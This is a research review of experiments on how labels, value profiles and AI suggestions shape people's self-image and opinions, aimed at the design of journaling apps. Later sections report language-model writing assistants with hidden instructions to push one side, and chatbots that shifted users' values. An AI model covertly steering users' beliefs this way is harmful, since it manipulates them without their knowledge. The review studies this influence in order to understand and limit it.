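Writing before seeing a label should offer some protection from its influence. The person with the entry about Sunday evenings described the decision in their own words first, much like a survey respondent who gets the open question before the closed ones. The next entry lacks this protection because it follows the previous night's label. Pew Research Center warns that people who have just answered closed questions are much more likely to mention the same ideas in a later open question, so it usually puts open questions near the beginning. However, a day is much longer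 than the few minutes between survey questions, and much of the influence could wear off overnight.

The user also sees less of the list. People given Schuman and Presser's card could compare five options and see roughly what was missing, but a user who sees only "caring" under an entry can't tell whether the alternatives included "ambition" or "faith". The label is also a judgment about the user from an outside source, which may have its own effect.

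There is little evidence on whether repetition strengthens these effects, and it is mixed. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analyzed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. In the poster study, people's original tastes seemed to return within weeks. These results suggest that a nightly label could keep a modest effect going without making it grow. But neither study used one day's answers to choose the next day's question, as an app can.

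People's own certainty probably matters more than the number of repetitions. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that the way researchers grouped options changed how people divided money and what they chose to consume. The effect was weaker among people whose preferences were strong or came easily to mind. A fixed list would then influence users who started a journal to find out what they care about more than users who already know.

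## Experiments on telling people what they value or believe

People who read a label under their journal entry get an outside description of who they are. For decades, psychologists have given people such descriptions, some true and some invented, and then measured what they did or believed. In the experiments below, the descriptions came from other people or looked like the participants' own survey answers.

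### Calling people generous or tidy

Social labelling means telling people they have a certain trait, which may lead them to act accordingly. *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) tested this on doorsteps in New Haven, Connecticut. A woman collecting for the Heart Association told a random half of the people who donated, "You are a generous person." She told a random half of those who refused that they were uncharitable. One to two weeks later, a man asked the same people to give to a multiple sclerosis charity, without knowing which of them she had labelled.

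Donors labeled "generous" gave 70 cents on average, and other donors gave 41 cents. Among people who had refused to donate, those labeled "uncharitable" gave 23 cents and the others gave 33 cents, but chance could explain that difference. Kraut suggests the people labeled "uncharitable" may have rejected the insult, or may have been giving too little for the label to make much difference.

The result for donors is less secure than it looks, because the second collector failed to reach 38% of those with the label and 17% of those without. Most of the people missed were not at home. But if all of them would have given nothing, the share of donors who gave again would be just under 40% in both groups, and the average gift would be 43 cents with the label and 34 cents without.

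Kraut also doubts that the label worked by giving donors new information about themselves. It may have drawn their attention to a small act they would otherwise have forgotten, from which they drew their own conclusion. Among people who received no label, the first gift hardly predicted the second, so people may not usually infer much about themselves from such small acts. A label under a journal entry could similarly draw attention to one act.

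Repeated labels are closer to what an app provides. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) had one group of fifth graders repeatedly hear that they were neat and tidy, and another that they should be. A third group heard neither. The description worked considerably better than the instruction. In a second experiment, second graders who repeatedly heard that they were good at maths improved their scores more than pupils who were urged to do better. A Macmillan textbook figure, *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, shows the last tests several weeks after the first ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that "you should be tidy" implies that the pupils are not, while "you are tidy" doesn't sound like persuasion. A value label doesn't sound like persuasion either, but a pupil who drops litter after such praise may worry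 about disappointing a teacher, a pressure that someone using a diary doesn't face.

Neither experiment shows that the labels changed how people saw themselves. Burger and Caldwell measured this directly in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (2003). People who were paid a dollar for signing a petition about homelessness saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did, and two days later fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive. Telling signers that they were helpful had the opposite effect.

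### Rokeach's value self-confrontation

The closest precedent for a values app is a method that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach developed at Michigan State University in the 1960s. Rokeach's survey has a fixed list of 18 goals in life, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, which people rank by importance. In value self-confrontation, they then learn what their ranking might imply about them. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Rokeach, describes the main version:

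1. Students ranked the 18 values, then guessed how Michigan State students ranked them on average.
2. They saw the real averages for 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said this suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's.
3. They said whether they sympathized with the civil rights movement.
4. They saw that civil rights activists ranked equality fifth and people who didn't sympathize with the movement ranked it seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that the second group wanted freedom only for themselves.
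5. They compared these figures with their own rankings and marked which of their rankings they were dissatisfied with.

Students in a control group only ranked the values. In the study Rokeach published in 1971, students who attended this single session ranked equality an average of 2.7 places higher after 15 to 17 months, compared with 0.3 places in the control group. Freedom had risen by 1.6 places, compared with 0.2. Their racial attitudes also became more favourable, but only at the later follow-ups. As late as 21 months after the session, they were more likely than the control group to take actions such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

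Rokeach's explanation has four steps:

1. People have an idea of who they are, such as "I'm fair-minded."
2. They can hold a value that conflicts with this idea without noticing.
3. When they notice the conflict, they become dissatisfied with themselves.
4. They then change the value to fit their idea of themselves, and their attitudes and behaviour follow.

If this is right, the method can move values only towards what people already think they are like. But the researchers assumed that most students saw themselves as egalitarian and never measured their self-image, which makes failures hard to interpret. In 1971, Waddell adapted the method to try to make Black students at a southern university more militant. The materials implied that students who were committed to helping Black people ranked "a world at peace" near the bottom. The students' rankings differed from a control group's immediately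 afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. Waddell took this as a weakness in the theory. McLellan replied that the students may not have thought of themselves as opposed to peace. That is plausible, but researchers can explain almost any failure this way if they don't measure self-image beforehand.

The method's success may also depend on its subject. At Michigan State, some students received the same argument with labour unions in place of civil rights and happiness in place of freedom. Their values changed no more than a control group's. When the argument kept civil rights and replaced only freedom, equality rose by about two places in students' rankings over six weeks. Suggesting that someone was selfish about civil rights may have been a powerful accusation on an American campus around 1970.

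McLellan tested which parts of the session mattered by dividing 300 students among the full version, three shortened versions and a control group. Four weeks later, students who had seen their peers' rankings without the experimenter's interpretation had not changed significantly. Neither had students who had received an interpretation of their own ranking without seeing their peers'. In an earlier experiment, Rokeach and McLellan had found that students who never ranked their own values in the session changed as much as those who did, so the session could work without a personal profile.

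An app that shows people their own values with a comment resembles one of the versions that failed. It would be closer to the full session if it also compared their values with those of other users and implied that a fair-minded person would score differently. But McLellan had only about 60 students per group and could have missed a small effect, and nobody received the feedback more than once. Privacy is unlikely to prevent an effect, because another study found that the method worked about equally well in anonymous groups and face to face.

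The comparison with peers may also have misled students. Freedom rose in their rankings even though the experimenter had implied that students already cared plenty about their own freedom, possibly because of how the table presented it. The table listed freedom first because it had the best average rank, but the average student in a similar sample ranked it only about fifth. Many students could have seen it in first place and wrongly concluded that they valued freedom less than their peers did. An app that ranked the values of "people like you" could create the same impression.

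### The Great American Values Test

In 1979, Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Milton Rokeach and Joel Grube tested the method on television with a half-hour programme, *The Great American Values Test*, co-hosted by the actor Ed Asner. It aired on the three network stations serving the Tri-Cities area of Washington state. The programme presented Americans' rankings of the values and encouraged viewers to think about equality, freedom and "a world of beauty", which the researchers linked to protecting the environment. People in the nearby city of Yakima could not see it and served as a comparison group.

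In their 1984 book about the experiment, the researchers reported that people who watched without interruption came to rank the promoted values higher. These viewers also gave more money when organisations with related aims wrote to them weeks later, a rare demonstration of a change in behaviour outside a university. But viewers chose whether to watch and whether to keep watching, and people who sit through a programme about values may be more likely to donate anyway. Comparing all residents of the two cities would avoid this problem but would dilute any effect, because many residents didn't watch. Because the programme aired in only one city and was withheld from only one other, it is also hard to rule out local explanations for any difference.

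Values can also shift without any experiment. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* compares Americans' rankings of the same 18 values in different years and reports that equality fell more than any other. An app company that surveyed its users twice, a year apart, could mistake a national trend like this for an effect of the app unless it also surveyed similar people who didn't use it.

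### Defending answers they never gave

Rokeach's students saw accurate reports of their own value rankings, but other researchers have given people false reports of their answers. Some of these experiments study choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. In the first, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Many people gave reasons for preferring that face.

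In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions, using a paper survey that secretly reversed two of the statements people had rated. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign to rate 12 policies that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter covertly stuck a different set of answers over theirs, moving an average of seven answers to the opposing coalition's side. When asked to justify some of the altered answers, participants corrected only 22%, usually saying that they had misread the question. The experimenter then added up which coalition the answers favoured. For 92% of the group, the total contradicted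 their original position, and every one of them accepted it as their own.

The false total is the part of this experiment most like a value profile, because it summarizes many answers and is hard to check from memory. People sometimes noticed a wrong answer, but those who received a wrong total did not reject it.

Voting intentions then moved towards the false total by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group whose answers the experimenter left alone. Hall and colleagues' main figure, that up to 48% were willing to consider changing sides, includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one coalition to the other, while another 19% became undecided. The researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session, so this study can't show whether the changes would have lasted.

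*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run twice at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 people and then 232, mostly of student age. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of these answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read their answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers waited a week before telling participants about the altered answers.

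Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how far their opinions then moved towards the false answer on a 100-point scale. Its figures are calculated from the researchers' combined estimates for both experiments.

| What participants did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
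| Accepted it and only read it aloud | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Corrected it after being asked to explain | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Corrected it after only reading it aloud | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A week later, 41% to 47% of the opinions for which people had accepted a false answer were still on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started. Among answers that the software had not altered, 12% to 17% had changed sides.

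These figures exaggerate the effect of false feedback, because people who accept a false answer tend to have weaker opinions, which might have drifted anyway. It is fairer to compare all altered answers with all unaltered ones, since the software selected at random which to alter. By that measure, the false feedback moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points within minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. This is still notable for a conversation of a few minutes, but nobody knows whether the effect would last a month.

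A journaling app differs from these experiments in ways that could affect whether people notice a wrong label. Participants saw what looked like their own answer, and few people suspect that a survey has changed what they wrote. App users know that software produced the label, and they can reread the entry. But a broad label such as "you value security" is harder to check than a specific statement such as "I want lower income taxes".

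### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

The psychologist Bertram Forer showed in 1949 how easily people accept broad descriptions of themselves. He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, gave them all the same sketch, presented as a description of each student's own personality. The sketch, which Forer had put together largely from an astrology book, said for example that the student was sociable at some times and reserved at others. The students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

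Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Later experiments found that people rate such descriptions as more accurate when they believe the descriptions were written for them personally, and that they accept flattering ones more readily. A value profile often meets both conditions, because it comes from a person's own diary and most values on the usual lists sound admirable.

A high accuracy rating from users is therefore weak evidence that a profile describes them in particular. Researchers could check whether users rate a stranger's profile just as highly. Forer measured only whether students accepted the sketch. People can agree with a horoscope and soon forget it, so the Barnum effect helps explain why people initially accept a label, but not why it would change them.

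### When people resist, and when labels last

People don't accept every description of themselves. The psychologist William Swann used the term self-verification for people's tendency to seek out and defend descriptions that match how they already see themselves, including unflattering ones. In a 1982 experiment, Swann and Craig Hill recruited people who saw themselves as either dominant or submissive, and had a stranger tell some of them that they seemed to be the opposite. Those who could respond acted more like their usual selves and changed their view of themselves little, while those who couldn't respond changed theirs more. A button that says "this isn't me" may therefore help a writer hold on to their own view, as well as correct the data.

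This is compatible with Rokeach's account of his own results. He changed students' values by confronting them with an unwelcome description, but on his account their idea of themselves stayed the same and their ranking of equality moved to fit it. Both theories predict that a firmly held self-image will persist. If so, an app could change what a person values by appealing to who they think they are, even if it could not persuade them that they are someone else.

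How sure people are about their own personality also matters. In a 1984 experiment by Swann and Robin Ely, interviewers formed a false expectation about whether the person they were about to question was extraverted. People who were sure of their personality gave answers that contradicted the expectation, while those who were unsure tended to give answers that supported it if the interviewer was confident. An app that uses today's label to choose tomorrow's question does something similar, and an unsure user might keep giving answers that support a wrong profile.

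The choice blindness experiments had mostly similar results. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people had been more confident about the answers they later corrected (77 out of 100) than about those they did not correct (58). They were also more likely to correct an answer if they had strongly agreed or disagreed, or if they scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, about half of the voters whom the false total did not sway mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before.

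Caring about a subject seems to protect people less than holding a strong opinion on it. Political involvement didn't predict correction in either Hall and colleagues' study or Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a further study in which 118 people corrected 58% of the altered answers. The only useful predictor was how extreme the original answer had been, not how central the opinion was to the person or how committed they were to it. A writer could therefore care deeply about family and still accept a wrong label about it if they had never settled what they thought.

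The evidence about explaining a label in one's own words is more mixed. Among the false answers that people accepted, those they had explained moved their opinions about 10 points further. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of the false ones, so those they still accepted may have come from people with especially weak opinions. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Talking for longer about an accepted answer made no clear difference either. Asking "Why does caring matter to you?" might therefore help some users notice a wrong label but lead those who don't notice to believe it more strongly.

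The person who gave up the promotion for Sunday evenings with their father would probably find "caring" plausible, whether or not it was their reason. They may object when the app builds a profile around family if they have always thought of themselves as ambitious. But if they never worked out whether they acted out of love or duty, they have no firm view of their own to compare with the label, and explaining why they are so caring might be the first time they have put their reasons into words.

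## Experiments on software that tells people how they feel or think

People may find it harder to argue with software than with another person, because they often assume the software has measured something they can't see. Researchers began to test this before today's language models existed, using skin sensors, mood meters and targeted advertisements. Those systems are now outdated, but few other experiments have varied what software tells people about themselves and measured the effect.

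### One signal, three descriptions

Skin conducts electricity slightly better when people sweat, and people sweat more when something excites or worries them. A sensor can therefore detect that someone is aroused, but not whether the feeling is pleasant. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues used this ambiguity in an experiment with 64 people. Their system presented skin readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or with no description.

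People reported emotions in line with the description they saw. Participants mentioned ways to test whether the system was right but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they thought the system had privileged information about their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively, which may help explain this trust.

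A racing heart is easy to reinterpret, so this result may exaggerate how much software can change a settled opinion. But some motives, such as a person's reason for keeping Sunday evenings free, are just as ambiguous, and an app that names one could influence the person's answer as much as the sensor did.

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A meter beside the text box supposedly showed how positive or negative the writing was, but it actually moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters, and drifted slowly towards one end. Participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

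Several participants tested the meter without discovering that it was random. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times and concluded that it rated both words as positive. A random needle would rise for both words about a quarter of the time. Another participant excused a poor reading by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with". A third, whose meter read lower than their own rating, explained that the week had been hard but the writing was close to neutral. Springer and colleagues suspect that this person thought the meter could detect feelings beyond those expressed in the text, but the comment could also be a polite complaint that the meter was wrong.

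The study is a small pilot. Four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each of these four. The researchers had no working meter for comparison, and a needle that drifts to either end will match a person's mood about half the time by chance. The study does show that people can use a random system for several minutes without noticing that it is random. Giving them a way to object may not be enough, since Springer and colleagues report that users of KnowMe, the earlier personality tool, hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed.

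### Advertisements that imply a label

Software can label people without showing them a label, because people who know that it chose an item based on their behaviour can work out how it has classified them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call this an implied social label. The term draws on earlier experiments in which people became kinder or tidier after someone told them they were kind or tidy. Across four studies in the paper, people adjusted their view of themselves to match what a targeted ad implied, and this affected what they did next.

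In an experiment described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed for ten minutes and then saw the same ad for an invented restaurant offering "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad matched their browsing and others that it matched their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students told that it matched their browsing were more likely to say the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes, and were more willing to buy a discount voucher for the restaurant.

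The effect also extended to behaviour unrelated to the product. People who thought their browsing had triggered an ad for a green product felt more environmentally conscious and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. However, the label implied by the ad had to be at least moderately accurate. Ads for outdoor equipment had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors.

This condition offers little protection against broad value labels, which sound plausible to most people. The experiments also suggest a drawback to explaining recommendations, although doing so is usually good practice. If a journaling app recommends an essay on ageing parents "because you often write about your father", the explanation helps the writer spot a mistake. But the writer also learns what kind of person the app has classified them as, which might affect them more than the recommendation alone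 would.

The ads in these studies implied neutral or flattering traits. *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, a master's thesis (Petro, 2020), tested an unflattering one. Students sent in their Instagram data, which Petro deleted unread, and most of them then saw an ad for fitness classes. One caption treated them as people who exercise, while the other told them to put the chips down and get off the couch. Petro told half of those who saw an ad that a system had chosen it using their data, and the other half that the system had failed and picked ads at random. Everyone then rated their own appearance from 1 (least favourable) to 4 (most favourable).

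| Caption | "Chosen using your data" | "Picked at random" |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Unflattering | 2.01 | 2.62 |

Students who saw the unflattering ad rated their looks at 2.01 if they thought it was meant for them and 2.62 if they thought it was random. Students who saw no ad rated theirs at 2.35, and none of the four groups that saw an ad differed reliably from them. The gap between 2.01 and 2.62 could mean that a personal insult lowers people's opinion of their looks, that an insult known to be random raises it, or a little of both. With 120 students in five groups, it is hard to tell.

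The manipulation also failed for the unflattering ad, since students told that it was based on their data considered it no more personal than the others did. Petro suggests they may have protected themselves by treating the ad as a malfunction, but that makes their lower self-ratings harder to explain. Petro also expected people to change their self-image because the ad made them feel watched, but found no evidence of this. The flattering ad had no effect either, unlike the flattering ads in the earlier studies. The sample probably left out the most cautious people, since only 145 of the 298 students who began the study handed over their data.

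Petro describes an experiment by Megan French (2018) that is closer to the case of a profile built from months of writing. Women who received career recommendations presented as based on their whole Facebook history changed how they saw themselves. They changed most when they thought the recommendation came from something about themselves, rather than from the system or chance. A writer is likely to think the same about a profile drawn from their own diary.

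### Help with naming thinking traps

The strongest evidence that automatic labels can help comes from a field study on the website of Mental Health America, a charity that offers screening tests and self-help tools. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, built a tool that helps people find thinking traps in a thought and then reframe it. It used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Visitors aged 13 and over went through these steps:

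1. They wrote down a thought that was troubling them, such as "I'll never complete my PhD".
2. They described the situation behind it, named the emotion they felt and rated its strength from 1 to 10.
3. The model ranked the likeliest traps from a fixed list of 13, and they selected the ones that seemed to fit.
4. The model suggested three rewritten thoughts. They could edit one, write their own, or ask for suggestions that were more practical, more supportive or closer to their situation.

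The main results come from 1,922 people.

| What people reported afterwards | Share |
|---|---|
| Their negative emotion was weaker | 68% |
| It was unchanged | 25% |
| It was stronger | 8% |
| They believed the rewritten thought | 80% |
| It helped them deal with the original thought | 66% |
| They had learned how to handle future negative thoughts | 67% |

These are good results for a free tool that people use alone, often while upset. Some users said it gave them "the right words", and others liked seeing several ways to look at a problem. Across the site, 15,531 people completed the exercise and the survey.

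But everyone in the study used the AI, so the study can't show how much the AI contributed. People tend to visit such a site when they feel particularly bad, and strong feelings often fade by themselves. Those who started above 7 on the emotion scale improved by 2.1 points on average and the rest by about 1 point, which is the pattern natural fading would produce. Also, 64% of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part left before the final survey. If 68% of all those who finished felt better and nobody who left did, the share among everyone who agreed to take part would be about 24%. The assumption about those who left is deliberately harsh, since some may have left because they already felt better.

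The randomized parts of the study compared versions of the tool. In one trial, half of the users could ask for more specific suggestions, and 39% of that group did. The whole group's negative emotions fell by 2.19 points, compared with 1.77 for the other users. Chance could explain this difference after a standard correction for testing five outcomes, and the other four outcomes showed no clear difference. In another trial, asking people to describe their situation made the rewritten thoughts slightly more helpful (3.31 out of 5 instead of 3.22).

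In a third trial, which bears more directly on the fixed list, half of the 1,850 users saw definitions and examples of the traps and tips for overcoming them. These explanations made no detectable difference to any outcome, including whether people felt they had learned a skill. Users in both groups picked traps from the list, so naming a trap may still have helped. Nobody has tested the tool without this step to see whether the labels have any effect beyond that of the rewriting.

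### When the gloomy thought is accurate

The model's first choice of trap was correct for about 63% of test thoughts, which is respectable given that random guessing among 13 traps would get about 8%. Users could also choose a different trap. Finding a trap in a thought that has none would be a worse error. In the researchers' example, the model gives the PhD student's thought a 70% likelihood of catastrophizing, 23% of fortune telling and 7% of overgeneralizing. These add up to 100%, so nothing is left for the possibility that the student is right.

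Suppose a tenant with an eviction notice writes, "I'm going to lose my home." The sentence predicts a bad outcome, so a model could reasonably label it fortune telling or catastrophizing, even though it might be true. If the label persuades the tenant that the danger is mostly imagined, they may put off getting legal advice. A cognitive therapist would usually ask about the notice first and, if the thought was accurate, turn to what the tenant could do. Software can do the same only if the tenant mentions the notice and the designers have planned for thoughts that turn out to be true.

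Research on coping gives some support to this worry. Allison Troy, Amanda Shallcross and Iris Mauss (2013) measured how well people could make themselves feel better by rethinking a sad situation. People who were better at this had fewer symptoms of depression if their recent stress was beyond their control, but more symptoms if they could have done something about its source. The study did not assign anyone to rethink their own problems, so it can't establish cause, but it fits the idea that rethinking a problem can get in the way of solving it.

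Some of Sharma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Users who asked for practical next steps reported better results on all five measures, though they chose the option themselves and may have had more solvable problems. The tool worked less well for thoughts about hopelessness, where negative emotion fell by 1.1 points compared with an average of 1.9. Lonely users also found their rewritten thoughts less helpful. Someone who writes that nobody is with them may be describing their life accurately, and rewording the thought won't change that. But hopelessness and loneliness may be harder to relieve whether or not the thoughts are true. The study didn't record which thoughts were accurate, so it can't separate these explanations.

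Some suggestions make the opposite mistake and accept too much of the original thought. Users flagged 301 of the 46,593 suggestions as inappropriate, and a few dozen of these repeated the person's own insult, as in "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." This rewrite presents a passing self-criticism as a fact to be endured. In the later reframing study by Yang and colleagues, some participants complained instead that cheerful rewrites denied what they felt.

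Gloomy thoughts can still be wrong. Thinking "I'm a failure" after one bad exam is an overgeneralization, and it can be a relief to learn that the pattern is common enough to have a name. The tool would be safer if it asked what evidence the person had before suggesting any thinking trap, and included "this may be accurate" among the choices.

### Trials with newer models

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment on values, though it gave people no labels. In each of three rounds, the 200 American adults in the study read about a stranger's dilemma, wrote advice, and answered a third of the questions in Schwartz's values questionnaire. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner wanted to live.

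In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without promoting any values or recommending a decision. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The researchers then calculated how far each person put personal interests ahead of social ones:

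personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each multiplier is the number of questions for that group of values. Compared with reading the summary, chatting raised this score by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, the group that includes achievement and power. All three models moved people in much the same direction, and how highly people rated the AI did not predict how far they moved.

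By the third round, when nobody used AI, the difference between the people who had chatted with it and those who had only read the summary had disappeared. About a third of the gap closed because the summary group shifted in the same direction as the chat group had, and the rest because the chat group moved back. The chats also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent on the dilemma could explain part of the original shift.

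This is good evidence that a neutral-sounding conversation can change which values people report, and that the change from one conversation needn't last long. When researchers test a journaling app, users who answer a values questionnaire straight after a session may therefore give answers that reflect that session. If the app chats as well as labels, the trial also needs a group that chats without labels, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of the labels from that of the conversation.

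Other recent trials have measured well-being or beliefs about oneself. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is a randomized trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app, with students at several institutions. The students used the app about 3.5 days a week, though the researchers required only two. Compared with a control group, they benefited mainly in positive feelings such as calm, and there was less evidence that the app eased negative ones. An app can therefore do people some good, but feeling calmer does not mean that they see themselves more accurately.

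*Bloom* (2025) compared two versions of an exercise app for four weeks, one with a language model and one without. Physical activity rose by almost the same amount in both groups. People's belief that they were active enough rose more with the language model, by 1.21 points compared with 0.76 without it. If the difference is real, the model changed how people judged their exercise more than how much they exercised. But only 54 people took part and the researchers measured ten outcomes, so one difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

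Software can also improve people's mood without changing a related belief. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people received criticism of their writing, some with an upbeat AI summary of the criticism. The summary made them feel better and more capable of revising the text, but confidence in their writing tended to fall whether or not they saw the summary. If developers of a journaling app judged its labels by users' mood after each entry, they would miss a similar loss of confidence.

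### The missing comparisons

People in these experiments used labelling tools for far less than a year. Sharma and colleagues' users did one exercise, and Rahman and colleagues' participants typically finished all three rounds in under half an hour. Studies of real journaling are often short too. *NoRe* (2025), which tested software that turns journal entries into music, followed 15 regular journal writers for seven days. The participants are also unrepresentative. In their review of emotion-tracking tools, Liu and colleagues found that most evaluations relied on young people at universities, who may have less settled views of themselves than older users.

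The experiments also didn't compare labels from a fixed list with descriptions written for the occasion, which is the comparison that matters most for a fixed taxonomy. Hollis and colleagues compared one preset description with another, and Sharma and colleagues gave everyone the same 13 traps. The studies therefore can't show whether the list itself has an effect or whether any confident outside description would do the same.

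Open labelling might well influence people more than a fixed list. Summers and colleagues found that implied labels work only when they are plausible. A description that mentions the writer's father and the Sunday evenings will usually sound more plausible than the single word "caring", so the writer may find the description harder to reject if it gets the motive wrong.

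## Experiments on what recommended ideas do to beliefs

After labelling an entry, a journaling app usually makes a suggestion, such as a question for tomorrow or an article to read. These suggestions could influence people who never see the label. The closest experiments involve writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence, and social media feeds, which choose the posts people read.

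### Suggestions for describing oneself

In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to guests on a home-sharing website. As people typed, a language model suggested ways to continue. The researchers had trained three versions of the model on sentences from real Airbnb hosts. One mostly suggested text about hobbies and interests, another about work and education, and the third about hospitality. Each participant got one version at random and didn't know which.

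| Average number of words about | Model that suggested interests | Model that suggested work | Model that suggested hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote roughly two to three times as much about their interests or their work when the model suggested that topic. How much they wrote about hospitality varied less, probably because the task called for it anyway.

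Even after the researchers allowed for how many suggested words each person accepted, people with the interests model still wrote about ten more words on their interests than people with the work model. Merely reading the suggestions seems to have steered people towards the topic. But the two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which model each person had used, which may have affected how they sorted unclear cases. Everyone in the study wrote with an assistant, so it can't show how much each model changed what people would have written alone.

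The suggestions affected what hosts mentioned but didn't necessarily make their introductions less truthful, since a host can be both a keen cyclist and an accountant. Poddar and colleagues point out that people partly infer what they are like from what they do, so describing themselves differently might change how they see themselves. They didn't test this. A journal could do this because people reread it. Someone whose app often asks about family will have many pages about family by the end of the year, and may take them as evidence that family mattered most.

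### Assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggestions can change opinions as well as topics. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

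People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for its side in any given sentence. Their own opinions also moved in a survey at the end of the session, where 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Overall, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. A shift of about 0.2 would put the average person with an assistant further towards its side than about 58% of the people who wrote alone. This effect is small, but the task took only about six minutes.

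The participants who wrote fastest followed the assistant's side most closely in their posts, possibly because they were paid and accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But among people who took four to six minutes, the posts also differed clearly between groups. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Of those who shared its view, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. These figures are approximate because the researchers asked people about their original opinion only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced their answers a little.

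In a paper published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues repeated the test with 2,582 people and more contentious subjects. People wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be able to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. Those who rejected every suggestion weren't a random group, but the result fits Poddar and colleagues' finding that reading a suggestion can influence people even if they don't accept it.

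An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that opinions shifted just as readily when researchers warned people about possible bias, before or after they wrote, and that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. As in the fault-tree experiments, excessive trust doesn't seem to be the main problem, so a notice in a journaling app that "AI can make mistakes" may do little to limit the influence of the app's suggestions.

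### Judging an idea before having one

To find out how suggestions gain this influence, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant. They then replayed each session on screen and asked what the person had been thinking at each point. Most accounts followed the same sequence:

1. A suggestion appears while the writer is still working out what to say, and they stop to read it.
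2. They ask themselves whether they agree with it, instead of asking what they think.
3. If they accept it, they adjust the wording and add examples from their own life, but usually keep the main idea.

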